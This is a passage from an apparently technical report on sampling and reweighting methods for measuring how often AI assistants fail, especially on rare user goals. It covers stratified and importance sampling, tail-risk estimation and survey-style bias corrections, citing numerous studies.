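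This is the right answer if the aim is to estimate the overall average. Kalton and Anderson (1986), writing about surveys of rare populations, distinguish this aim from describing the rare group itself. A survey might measure the proportion of people with hearing defects who have hearing aids, which describes the group, or the cost of treating such defects per person across the whole population, which is an overall average. For a bad goal in the example, the corresponding figures are its 80% failure rate and the 0.016 percentage points it adds to the overall rate.

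If developers instead want to weight every goal equally in the average, they can leave Nₕ out of the formula. Each bad goal then gets about three tests and each common goal about one. Developers who care about both averages can give every goal a minimum number of tests, as Lv and colleagues do for rare categories, and allocate the rest with Neyman's formula.

#### Estimating the standard deviations

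Neyman allocation requires the standard deviations before testing, when nobody knows them. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate them with a cheaper model. This model answers each question ten times, and the researchers sort the questions into five strata by how much the ten answers differ in meaning. They also calculate pₕ, the average share of answers that match the most common one, and set

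nₕ ∝ Nₕ(√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) + 0.75)

The method was more accurate than uniform sampling on four benchmarks with known correct answers. With 70 graded answers, it reduced the mean squared error by up to 28%, which makes the typical error about 15% smaller. It matched the precision of uniform sampling with 15% to 28% fewer graded answers, or 22.9% fewer on average. In one comparison, it cut the squared error by 16% on average, compared with 17% using the true standard deviations and 9% when the tests were divided among the same strata in proportion to their size.

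This reduces the number of tests needed to estimate an average but does little to find rare goals. The square root in the formula is at most 0.5, so the term in brackets lies between 0.75 and 1.25, and no stratum is sampled more than 1.67 times as densely as another. A goal that would get 0.2 tests in a proportional sample would get at most about 0.33.

Poor guesses about the standard deviations can make the estimate less accurate than random sampling would. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) estimates the average score that people give to translations. For English to German, the typical error was 0.171 with random sampling and 0.158 when the number of tests from each document was proportional to its size. It rose to 0.213 when the researchers used automatic quality scores to approximate Neyman allocation. For Chinese to English, the three figures were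 0.290, 0.250 and 0.356.

Other studies also find that the benefit depends on the strata. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), the best choices saved up to half the labelling work, while the worst did no better than random sampling. The paper finds that a small pilot sample helps set the allocation, especially when the relevant content is scarce. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) reports savings on image classification from none to about tenfold. Its best strata grouped images by how likely the classifier was to be right, and proportional allocation worked reliably. Strata like these improve the estimate of the average because they group requests by difficulty, whatever their subject, so a legal question the model answers badly may share a stratum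 with a difficult programming task.

### Finding rare goals in the log

To test one request for every rare goal, developers need a complete list of goals and a label on every request. A list based on a sample of the log will miss many rare goals, and clustering can merge them into larger groups.

Small labelling errors matter much more for rare goals than for common ones. Suppose a model labels 95% of the 100,000 conversations correctly and spreads the other 5,000 evenly across the 500 rare goals. Each rare goal then has about 19 correctly labelled conversations and 10 that belong to other goals. A request drawn from this group has only a 66% chance of being about the rare goal, so the number of bad goals with a failing test drops from 40 to about 26.

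These errors don't bias the overall failure rate. Liu and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate is correct on average for any division into strata, as long as each stratum gets at least one test. A team could therefore report an accurate overall rate without noticing that a third of its tests on rare goals actually involve other goals.

#### Screening and two-phase sampling

Survey researchers face the same problem when no list identifies the people they want to study. *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* (2009) discusses ways to find them, including large-scale screening, two-phase sampling and combining several lists. Screening means checking many people to find the few who qualify. Screening the example log at random would mean reading about 5,000 conversations to find one with a particular rare goal.

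*Intent Induction from Conversations for Task-Oriented Dialogue Track at DSTC 11* (2023), which describes a competition on customer support conversations, warns that annotating many conversations may still produce only a few examples of infrequent intents. The organisers therefore collected test examples separately for a fixed list of intents, which left out any intent with fewer than four annotated examples in the conversations. Collecting examples directly solves the shortage for intents on the list, but a new intent still has to turn up during annotation to be added to the list.

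Two-phase sampling reduces the number of conversations people have to read by starting with a rough check. A keyword search might flag 1,000 conversations that could be about contesting a water bill, including 18 of the 20 that really are. A person reading the flagged group would find a real one in about every 56 conversations, instead of one in every 5,000. To estimate the goal's failure rate without bias, the developers would also have to sample the unflagged conversations, because the two requests the search missed may use unusual wording and fail more often.

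Once someone has described a rare group, a model can help find its other members. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on groups of errors in toxic comment detection. In each round, a person labels the examples with the least certain predictions. On several groups, this method achieved competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available labels. People had already defined these groups, so the result is better evidence that the method reduces the labelling needed than that it can discover unknown groups.

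#### Adaptive cluster sampling

If rare cases tend to occur close together, finding one makes it worth searching nearby. In *Adaptive cluster sampling*, Thompson (1989) turns this idea into a sampling method. *Adaptive rectangular sampling* describes the method's original use in field surveys that divide an area into squares. Researchers first choose squares in a conventional way, usually at random. If they find what they are looking for in a square, they also search its neighbours, and they continue outwards as long as they keep finding it.

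In a usage log, the neighbours of a request could be the requests closest to it in meaning. Suppose the developers draw 1,000 conversations proportionally and see about 30 failures, including 8 on bad goals. They then test the five nearest neighbours of each failed request, all of which share its goal. About four of the five will fail if the goal is bad, while usually none will if it is common. The developers can therefore identify which of the 30 failures belong to a bad goal with about 150 extra tests.

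The simple average over all the tests would now be about 5.7% instead of 3.05%, because the developers added tests where they had already seen failures. Thompson derives estimators that remove this bias and shows that they can be more precise than conventional ones when a population is rare and clustered. Meeden and Qureshi note that the method can reduce variance without relying on a model of the population (*Adaptive cluster sampling, a quasi Bayesian approach*, 2024).

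The method still depends on the first sample. In the example, it reveals more about the 7 bad goals that happened to produce a failure but does not find the other 43, unless some of them are close in meaning to the 7. It is therefore more useful after testing each rare goal once than instead of doing so.

### Importance sampling

Developers can also give every request its own chance of selection, without dividing the log into strata. In importance sampling, they usually base these chances on a score that predicts failure. Let p(x) be the share of request x in the log and q(x) its chance of selection on each draw. The estimated overall failure rate is

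R = (1/n) × [z₁p(x₁)/q(x₁) + z₂p(x₂)/q(x₂) + … + zₙp(xₙ)/q(xₙ)]

where z is 1 if the assistant fails on the request and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the sampling weight. A failure counts for half as much if the request was twice as likely to be selected as its share of the log would imply.

In the 520-goal example, developers could raise the chance of drawing each rare goal from 0.02% to 0.1% and lower the average chance for a common goal from 4.5% to 2.5%. Failures on rare goals would then have a weight of 0.2 and those on common goals a weight of 1.8. Each rare goal would get one test on average, as in the stratified design, but some would get several by chance and 37% would get none. The sample would therefore expose about 28 bad goals, compared with 40 in the stratified design. Importance sampling is useful when developers have a good failure score but no list of goals. If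 they have a list, stratified sampling covers it better.

#### The support condition

Importance sampling works only if every request that could fail has some chance of selection, a requirement called the support condition. Suppose developers sample only conversations in which users complained, and nobody complains about the 50 bad goals. Those goals account for 0.80 percentage points of the 3.05% failure rate, so the estimate will settle at 2.25% or less, however many conversations they draw. Weighting can't correct this because the sample contains no failures on those goals.

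A tiny chance of being sampled satisfies the condition but can make the estimate very unstable. Suppose a score gives one goal that the system handles badly a hundredth of the chance it would have in a proportional sample, so that a sample of 1,000 includes it only about 0.2% of the time. When the goal is included, a single failure has a weight of 100 and adds 10 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. The estimate is still correct on average, but it is usually slightly too low and occasionally far too high.

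Liu and colleagues found that two importance-weighted methods failed to beat uniform sampling on any of their benchmarks. They attribute this to the smaller model sometimes being confident about questions on which the larger model was uncertain. Those questions had a low chance of selection and therefore large weights, which dominated the estimates. Improving the measure of uncertainty did not solve the problem, so the researchers used stratified sampling instead.

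A common safeguard is to draw part of the sample at random from the log. If 10% of draws are made this way, no weight can exceed 10, and one failure in a sample of 1,000 can add at most one percentage point to the estimated failure rate.

#### What the score has to predict

Developers would get the most precise estimate of the overall failure rate by drawing only requests that fail, in proportion to their share of the log. This sample would also be very good at finding bad goals. A bad goal in the example accounts for 0.52% of failures, so 1,000 draws would include about five of its requests. But developers would need to know which requests fail before testing them.

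In practice, developers choose what to sample more heavily using a score based on past failures or on the model's own uncertainty. Such a score can help with a rare goal if failures on that goal look like ones the developers have already seen. Otherwise, the goal may get fewer tests than it would in a proportional sample.

### Stratified importance sampling at Amazon

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines stratified sampling with importance sampling to monitor classifiers, models that sort cases into categories. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro divide the cases into strata, give each stratum tests in proportion to its size, and use importance sampling within it. They use proportional allocation because they consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible without many labelled cases.

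The two Amazon researchers compared the methods in simulations on six datasets. The table shows random sampling's squared error divided by each method's, so a value below 1 means the method did worse than random sampling.

| Data and share misclassified | Tests | Strata only | Importance sampling only | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits, MNIST (0.99%) | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
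| Breast cancer (2.46%) | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default (18.88%) | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Proprietary (0.44%) | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary (0.44%) | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Photographs, CIFAR10 (18.83%) | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Handwritten digits, Digits (3.78%) | 80 | not shown | 3.44 | 2.20 |

The combined method lost to plain importance sampling in the last three rows. The losses on the proprietary data and CIFAR10 are well within the variation between simulations, but the loss on Digits is harder to attribute to that variation. Plain importance sampling can send more tests to strata with many failures, which the combined method can't do. However, the combined method fixes the number of tests in each stratum instead of leaving it to chance. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that the combined method does better when the benefit of fixing these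 numbers outweighs the loss from not sending more tests to strata with many failures.

Developers who can grade answers in several batches can improve the estimate further by updating the sampling chances after each batch. On MNIST, an adaptive version of importance sampling reduced the squared error by a factor of 10.31 with 100 tests.

These results concern estimating a low error rate with few tests, and the method as tested would cover rare goals poorly. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro merged very small strata into neighbouring ones to keep the estimates stable. Their procedure also rounds each stratum's number of tests down, so if each rare goal in the 520-goal example had its own stratum, its 0.2 tests would become zero.

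### Five-Nines and concentrated failures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, study language models that almost always answer correctly. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000 answers. Estimating a failure rate that low to within about 10% takes around 10 million random tests, so the researchers use importance sampling to concentrate on likely failures.

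Researchers took nine templates for school maths problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Failures were often concentrated on particular values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, run at low reasoning effort, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In another problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

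The researchers find such values automatically with the cross-entropy method:

1. They draw problems at random, with every value equally likely.
2. They see which problems the model gets wrong and raise the chances of the values that appear in them.
3. They draw new problems with the updated chances and repeat the process for ten rounds.
4. They mix in 10% to 50% of the original uniform distribution, which keeps the weights bounded, and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

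Uniform sampling needed between about 1 and 156 times as many tests as the method to reach the same precision. Most of the gains were above 2, but 156 was exceptional. Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when a majority vote over several answers was wrong. The gain of 156 was for Gemini on one template, with 16 answers per vote. With 4 answers per vote, the gain on the same template was only 1.06. Voting removes random errors and leaves those caused by particular inputs, which the method can learn. Users of an assistant usually see a single answer, so the smaller gains are probably a better guide for developers.

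#### Applying the method to a log

Five-Nines measures rare failures on a known set of problems. The researchers wrote the templates, chose the possible values and made all versions equally likely, so they knew nothing was missing. A fraction such as 2/7 is also common enough to appear many times in a few thousand draws.

The method is harder to apply to rare goals because it adjusts the chances of selection based on the failures it finds, and a round with no failures leaves them unchanged. In the 520-goal example, a first round of 1,000 proportional draws would produce failures on about 7 bad goals. If each goal had its own chance of selection, later rounds would draw those 7 more often and most of the other 43 bad goals less often. The method would work better if goals shared features. For example, failures on questions about one country's housing law might lead it to sample more questions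 about local law, including some on goals that the first round missed.

### Tail probabilities and the choice of prompts

Importance sampling recovers the failure rate for the original distribution p, so the result is only as meaningful as p. In the 520-goal example, the same failure rates average to 3.05% when the developers weight goals by traffic and 12.1% when they weight every goal equally.

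*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. The paper's method, RareTrap, estimates the probability of extreme behaviour, such as an answer of at least 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It needs a precisely defined distribution of prompts, so the researchers create an artificial one. They use a "surrogate" language model to turn random numbers into 40-token strings, then give these strings to the model they are testing.

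RareTrap usually starts with 1,000 prompts and keeps the 10% that produced the most extreme answers. It then generates variations on those prompts whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeats the selection until enough answers pass the threshold. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, RareTrap selected the top 10% three times, and about 23% of the answers in the final sample then exceeded 6,000 tokens. The estimated probability of an answer that long was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 1 in 4,300.

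Changing the surrogate changed some estimates by nearly two orders of magnitude. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 produced answers of at least 20,000 tokens for 54.5% of prompts built with its own vocabulary, but for only 0.93% of those built with the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B. For Mistral-7B, the same switch raised the rate from 1.9% to 9.0%. Eshra and colleagues conclude that each surrogate defines a different quantity to measure, and that none of the results estimate how common such long answers are in deployment.

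Estimates made with the same surrogate are still useful for comparing models, because every model gets prompts from the same distribution. But those prompts are random strings of tokens, which people are unlikely to type into an assistant, so we can learn little from the estimates about rare user goals.

### Rare answers to known prompts

Some studies keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model answers it badly. The prompt can be ordinary, so these methods concern rare failures rather than rare goals.

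In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered once with its most likely words, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling needs, by altering each model to make harmful answers more likely and using importance sampling to correct for the change. Innocently rewording a request could change this probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt may not apply to others with the same goal.

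The method in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* by Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) also makes failures more common, by reversing the changes safety training made to the model's choice of words, and then estimates their original rate. With about 1,000 graded answers, it can estimate failure rates as low as 1 in 100,000, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. It requires the model's full word probabilities before and after safety training, which developers have but outside testers often don't.

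Testing each prompt only a few times can give an accurate average failure rate but miss many of the prompts that sometimes fail. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* shows this with 5,694 prompts that test whether a model gives unsafe answers. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe answers was 7.50% with five answers per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled from 771 to 1,554.

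The study then trained a model on the first five answers to predict which of the remaining prompts would fail later. The 10% of prompts with the highest predicted risk contained 25.4% of the hidden failures, or 2.54 times as many as a random 10% would. Simply picking the prompts closest in meaning to known failures did almost as well, at 2.40 times.

This is one of the more encouraging results for rare goals, because the training data for each prediction excluded other prompts with the same intent. Failures on some intents therefore helped to predict failures on others. But all the prompts came from a safety benchmark, where failing means giving an unsafe answer, so the result may not apply to failures caused by missing facts or tools.

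### Direct evidence on rare kinds of requests

*RealCompanion* (2026), which tests whether models can understand people from their long conversation histories, is one of the closest examples of oversampling from real conversations. Its developers first drew 1,227 user messages without considering whether an answer would require information from earlier conversations. They could score 1,169 of these, of which only 40 required such information. They then screened all 11,581 unused messages and found 364 more scoreable ones that required it, bringing the total to 404.

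The developers calculate rates for ordinary traffic from the first, random sample only, so they don't treat an enriched sample as typical. They use the extra messages only to compare requests that need earlier information, because the random sample has just 40 of these. The screening seems to have worked well, since it found about 3% of the messages, close to the share in the random sample. But requests with many different goals can need earlier information, and at about 3% such requests are far more common than a goal with 0.02% of traffic.

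*Low-Shot Validation* (2021) deals with much rarer cases. It tests image classifiers for categories that make up at most 0.1% of the images, such as baby strollers that a self-driving car must recognise. With random sampling, people may have to label thousands of images to find a few examples. The method alternates between labelling images and improving its estimate of how likely each image is to show the category, then uses these estimates for importance sampling. It covers rare kinds of cases as well as rare errors, but developers must already know the category and have a classifier for it.

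Research on rare goals in a commercial assistant has focused on training. *Handling Long-Tail Queries with Slice-Aware Conversational Systems* (2021) tries to improve performance on important requests with little traffic, either by repeating rare examples in the training data or by adding a specialised component for each rare intent. The components improved more of the rare intents and caused less unexpected harm to performance, but the overall difference was marginal. The study did not test whether oversampling these intents in a test set would reveal more failures.

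No published study appears to have drawn both a proportional and a stratified test set from the same assistant's log and compared how many badly served goals each revealed. A company could do this with a large replay like OpenAI's. It would sort 200,000 replayed conversations by goal, grade the answers, and have people check the labels and grades for a sample of rare goals. It could then draw many 1,000-request test sets with each method and count the badly served goals they revealed. If it drew the stratified sets using only the automatic labels, the comparison would also show how much of their advantage remains despite ordinary labelling errors.

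## Reweighting logs towards what people wanted to ask

When developers oversample rare goals, they set each request's chance of selection, so they can correct for the oversampling exactly. But users also affect what enters a log, because they give up on some goals and never try others, and nobody knows how likely they were to make each request they had in mind. To estimate the failure rate over the requests people wanted to make, developers have to estimate these probabilities or learn about demand from another source.

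The weights change how much each failure counts, but they don't add failures to the test set. Suppose, in the 520-goal example, that past failures have cut requests for each bad goal to a quarter of the demand for it. The failure rate weighted by demand would be 5.3% instead of 3.05%. A proportional sample of 1,000 requests would still contain only about ten for bad goals and reveal failures on about seven of the 50 bad goals.

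### Three ways to calculate weights

Inverse-probability weighting applies the Horvitz–Thompson idea to chances that developers have to estimate. If a request that someone wanted to make had probability π of reaching the log, it stands for 1/π wanted requests. The estimated failure rate is

R = (z₁/π₁ + z₂/π₂ + … + zₙ/πₙ) / (1/π₁ + 1/π₂ + … + 1/πₙ)

where z is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is reliable only if the values of π are about right and none of them is zero. Small values matter most. If a request had a 2% chance of reaching the log and developers estimate 1%, it counts for 100 requests instead of 50.

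Post-stratification avoids estimating π by using totals from outside the log. It is the failure-rate identity with demand shares dᵢ in place of logged shares, and with failure rates measured on logged requests:

R = d₁f₁ + d₂f₂ + … + dₖfₖ

Reweighting assumes that the logged requests for each goal resemble the ones that never reached the log. Suppose half of the tax questions people want to ask are easy, with a 10% failure rate, and half are hard, with a 90% failure rate. The true failure rate is 50%. If people have given up on so many hard questions that 80% of the logged ones are easy, the measured failure rate is 26%, and knowing the total demand for tax help doesn't correct it.

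Covariate-shift weighting, which the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed in 2000, compares individual requests instead of whole goals. Each request x gets the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) is how common such a request is in the log and q(x) how common it is in the target population. Developers who have a sample of requests from the target population can train a classifier to tell them apart from logged ones, and calculate the ratio from its predicted probabilities. The method assumes that a given request is equally likely to fail in both populations, and that every kind of request in the target population also occurs in the log. Shimodaira also considered raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which leaves some bias but makes the result less erratic.

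### Correcting the two-goal example

In the model of dissatisfied users, two goals each attract 100 new users per round, but the logged failure rate settles at 9.1% instead of 27.5%. The correction below adds to the work of Hashimoto and colleagues and keeps the rule that users leave after their first failure. New users therefore make 20 requests on average if the failure rate is 5%, and two if it is 50%. To count each person equally, developers can weight each request by the failure rate for its goal, which is 1/20 or 1/2.

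| | Goal with 5% failures | Goal with 50% failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New users per round | 100 | 100 |
| Logged requests per round | 2,000 | 200 |
| Weight per request | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Weighted requests | 100 | 100 |
| Weighted failures | 5 | 50 |

The corrected failure rate is 55/200, or 27.5%.

#### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because a few cases have a large influence on it. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's effective sample size gives the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative:

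effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

A proportional sample of 1,000 logged requests contains about 909 for the better goal and 91 for the worse one. The formula gives an effective sample size of about 330, which is too high here because it assumes that results vary equally for both goals, when they vary more for the heavily weighted one. The standard error is 2.9 percentage points, the same as for about 230 requests drawn directly from demand.

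Developers can avoid most of this loss if the log contains plenty of requests for both goals. If they test 500 requests for each goal and average the two failure rates, the standard error is 1.2 points with the same number of tests.

The calculation also assumes that developers already know the failure rates they use as weights. If they estimate those rates from the same 1,000 tests, the standard error rises to about 4.2 points. The method does not work for rare goals, because a goal with one test gets a weight of zero if the test passes and the maximum weight if it fails.

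#### When the retention rule is wrong

Hashimoto and colleagues treat the retention rule as unknown in practice. The next table shows the results when developers use weights proportional to the failure rate and those weights are wrong. Weighting the two goals by demand would give 27.5% in every row.

| Situation | Logged failure rate | After weighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule holds and user numbers have settled | 9.1% | 27.5% |
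| The rule holds, but only five rounds have passed | 17.2% | 40.5% |
| One failure in five drives a user away, and 10% leave anyway | 21.0% | 43.1% |
| The rule holds, but a bad reputation halves arrivals for the worse goal | 7.1% | 20.0% |

In the second and third rows, the correction makes the estimate worse. The logged rate was too low by 10.3 and 6.5 points, and the weighted rate is too high by 13.0 and 15.6. Developers can't tell from the log alone which row matches their situation. A goal with few requests may be unpopular, or people may have given up on it, and the two explanations require different weights.

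Reweighting can't account for a goal with no logged cases. Suppose another 100 people per round want something the product can't do, so they never ask. The failure rate over everything people wanted would be 51.7%, but the estimate from the weighted log would still be 27.5%. Hashimoto and colleagues make the same point about training, where no algorithm can control the error on a group that has almost no chance of appearing in the data.

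### Why a very large log can still mislead

A company with a billion logged requests might hope that the sheer quantity makes up for the missing ones. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why it usually doesn't. If a data set records n members of a population of N, the error in its average is exactly

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured value, and ρ is the correlation between a member's value and whether the data set includes that member. Random sampling keeps ρ extremely close to zero. When people choose whether to be included, ρ can be much larger, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it.

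Suppose people want to make 2 million requests, the assistant would fail on 10% of them, and half of the 2 million reach the log. Because some people have learned what not to ask, requests that would fail have a 42.5% chance of being logged, while the others have a 50.8% chance. The correlation between failing and being logged is only −0.05, but the logged failure rate is 8.5% instead of 10%. This error of 1.5 points is more than 50 times the usual standard error for a million requests, which is about 0.03 points. A random sample of 400 of the 2 million requests people wanted to make would typically be as accurate as the million logged ones.

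Meng applied the formula to the 2016 US presidential election. Pre-election polls may together have reached about 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. Meng used a large election survey to put the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it at −0.005. With that correlation, the 2.3 million responses were about as accurate as a true random sample of 400. The correlation could be measured only because the election result was known. It can't be estimated from the sample alone, because the sample leaves out everyone who didn't respond, just as a log leaves out the requests people decided not to make.

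Weighting reduces the error only if it lowers the correlation enough to offset the effect of unequal weights. In the two-goal example, the weights multiply the rest of the formula by about 1.74, so they must cut the correlation by more than 42% to reduce the error. Meng doubts that estimated weights can lower the correlation to the level of a random sample, particularly in a large population.

#### Two meanings of effective sample size

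Kish's formula measures only the precision lost through unequal weights. The weights themselves may also be wrong, so an estimate with an effective sample of 330 may be less accurate than one from 330 random requests. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, calculated a second measure that includes bias.

"Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake" compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. In May 2021, a survey of about 250,000 Facebook users per week overestimated the share by 17 percentage points, even after weighting. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by random sampling of postal addresses, was off by 4.2 points.

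By Kish's measure, the Facebook survey's unequal weights reduced its effective sample to roughly 170,000. Once Bradley and colleagues included bias, the effective sample in April was below 10. Part of the Facebook survey's error came from not weighting by education or race, but the Census Bureau survey weighted by both and was still more than ten points too high.

### How well weighting has worked

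Researchers can test weighting when they know the right answer from another source. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) compared more than 30,000 interviews with online panel volunteers to high-quality US government surveys on 24 questions. The unweighted answers were off by 8.4 points on average. The best weighting procedure tested reduced this to about 6 points, so around 70% of the bias remained.

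In a Pew Research Center study of survey weighting, the choice of variables to weight by mattered more than the statistical method. Adding political variables, such as party and voter registration, to basic demographics removed another 1.4 points of bias on average. The simplest method was raking, which adjusts the weights until the sample matches known totals for each variable. More complex methods never removed more than 0.3 points beyond what raking did. Propensity weighting, the survey version of inverse-probability weighting, uses each person's estimated chance of taking part and was never more effective than raking.

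The gains were largest where the weighting variables were closely related to the question. Weighting that included the political variables cut the average error on political engagement from 22.3 points to 10.6. For personal finance, the same variables made the results slightly worse. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 improved the best result by only 0.2 points. Google (2019) tested its own survey product against similar benchmarks and found that weighting reduced the error by 10%, compared with 24% for the Pew data.

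Weighting usage logs by country or account type may barely help if people of every kind have given up on the same goals. The weights need to reflect why people gave up, which is harder to observe than where they live.

#### A test with simulated user ratings

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested weighting on the ratings that users give an assistant's answers. They started with 20,000 answers that GPT-4 had scored, of which 62.5% counted as good. They hid these scores and simulated users who rated only some answers. The chance of a rating varied by topic, and in most runs it was also higher for bad answers. The table shows the error, in percentage points, of three estimates of the share of good answers.

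| How much likelier bad answers were to get a rating | Raw ratings | Inverse-probability weighting by topic | Model with prior assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally likely | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| Up to 3 times | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| Up to 10 times | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| Up to 30 times | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Weighting by topic was almost exact when the chance of a rating depended only on topic, because the weights then corrected for everything that affected that chance. When users also reacted to quality, the same weighting removed only about a third of the error. The tax questions above have this problem, because people gave up on the hard ones.

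The model in the last column did better because Morandi and Viswanathan gave it information about how users behave. It started from the assumptions that about 7% of good answers are rated and that bad ones are rated about 2.5 times as often. The simulation drew the first rate from between 2% and 12%, so the assumption was centred on the right value. Developers may know less about their own users. When quality had no effect on ratings, the second assumption was wrong, and the model did worse than the raw ratings. Similar models without such assumptions missed by 22 to 33 points in the "up to 10 times" case.

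This is the closest readily available test on language-model data, but it corrects for which users leave ratings, not for which requests people make. Every request was in the data, so Morandi and Viswanathan knew how common each topic was. Developers don't know how common each topic is among the requests people want to make. The clustering also discarded 49% of the answers because their topics were too sparse, which is where rare goals would be. Morandi and Viswanathan leave a check against labelled production data to future work. Published examples of companies reweighting their logs by outside estimates of demand are hard to find, though some companies may have done this without publishing the results.

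*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses post-stratification in an easier setting. It rewrites benchmark questions in different styles and drops any rewrite that changes the meaning, which happens more often with hard questions. It then weights the remaining questions to restore the original mix of difficulty. That mix is known because the full list of original questions is available, whereas nobody has a list of the requests that users decided not to make.

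### Where evidence of demand could come from

New users' first requests are the easiest evidence to collect, and developers who sample only those requests don't need any weights. In the two-goal model, new users split evenly between the goals, so the failure rate on their first requests is 27.5% under any retention rule.

First requests have biases too. A product's reputation affects who tries it and what they try, as in the last row of the retention table. People may begin with a greeting or a simple test, and someone with ten goals has only one first request. The requests also need to be recent, because people who start using a product later can have different habits, as Hicke and Tomlinson found with Copilot. Rare goals remain rare in this sample. If a tenth of the 100,000 conversations in the 520-goal example came from first-time users, each rare goal would appear in about two of those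 conversations.

Surveys can reach people who don't use an assistant. For *Attention to Non-Adopters*, Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025) surveyed 136 non-adopters, who rarely or never used chatbots, and 94 people who used them at least a few times a week. Each person chose the three kinds of task that mattered most to them. The non-adopters were more than four times as likely to choose physical tasks and 60% more likely to choose caregiving. Some of the 23 people interviewed separately wanted help with insurance, immigration rules or a pension. Zhou and colleagues suggest giving non-adopters' data more weight when building and testing models.

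The survey measured what mattered to people, which isn't the same as what they would ask a chatbot. Someone may care a lot about lifting a disabled parent safely and still prefer to ask a nurse. Researchers could survey former users about what they tried and gave up on, but people forget failed attempts and can't report failures they never noticed.

Online panels also include few non-users. When Zhou and colleagues recruited 500 Americans through the research platform Prolific in September 2025, fewer than 5% had never used a chatbot. In a national survey that June, 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT. If developers weighted 25 non-users in a sample of 500 to represent 66% of it, the effective sample size under Kish's formula would be only about 57.

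That weighting would also be a mistake if the target population were current users. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) compares ways of weighting a survey of people who use AI assistants. The weightings that aimed to represent AI users gave similar results, but weighting to the general population moved the estimates by 3.6 points on average and cut the effective sample to about 620, less than a third of the responses. Developers therefore have to decide whose demand they want to measure before they calculate weights.

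Support tickets can reveal goals missing from the log, since people write in to ask for features a product doesn't have. A single ticket is enough to show that a goal exists, but the number of tickets is a poor measure of demand. Tickets come from users who noticed a problem and thought it worth reporting, and business customers with a support contract may write far more often than people with free accounts.

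Search queries include those of many people who have never tried the assistant, or have stopped using it for a particular goal. But only search companies have large numbers of these queries, and a short query often leaves the goal unclear. People also use search engines for things they wouldn't ask an assistant, such as finding a website's login page. As they move easier questions to assistants, the remaining searches may overstate demand for harder ones.

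Lists of occupational tasks, such as the US government's O*NET database, don't depend on anyone having used an AI product. Developers can combine them with employment figures to estimate how many people do each task, then look for common tasks that hardly appear in the log. But the lists leave out private matters, such as a tenant's dispute or a family's care arrangements. They also include work that no chatbot can do, and people may never need help with a task that takes up much of their week.

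These sources are better at showing that a goal is underrepresented than at measuring its exact share. They are most convincing when they agree despite having different biases. For example, if newcomers often ask for help with pension forms, former users say they gave up asking for it, and long-term users rarely ask, failures are a likely reason the log contains few such requests.

### Reporting a range

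Developers who can't settle on one set of weights can calculate the failure rate under every set they consider plausible. Martinez recommends this in *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) for measuring how often AI-generated answers cite a particular source or brand, which depends on the mix of test prompts. Using published data on three groups of search queries, Martinez found that the share of queries that produced an AI-generated answer was 39.7% under one weighting and 70.5% under another, although the rate within each group stayed the same.

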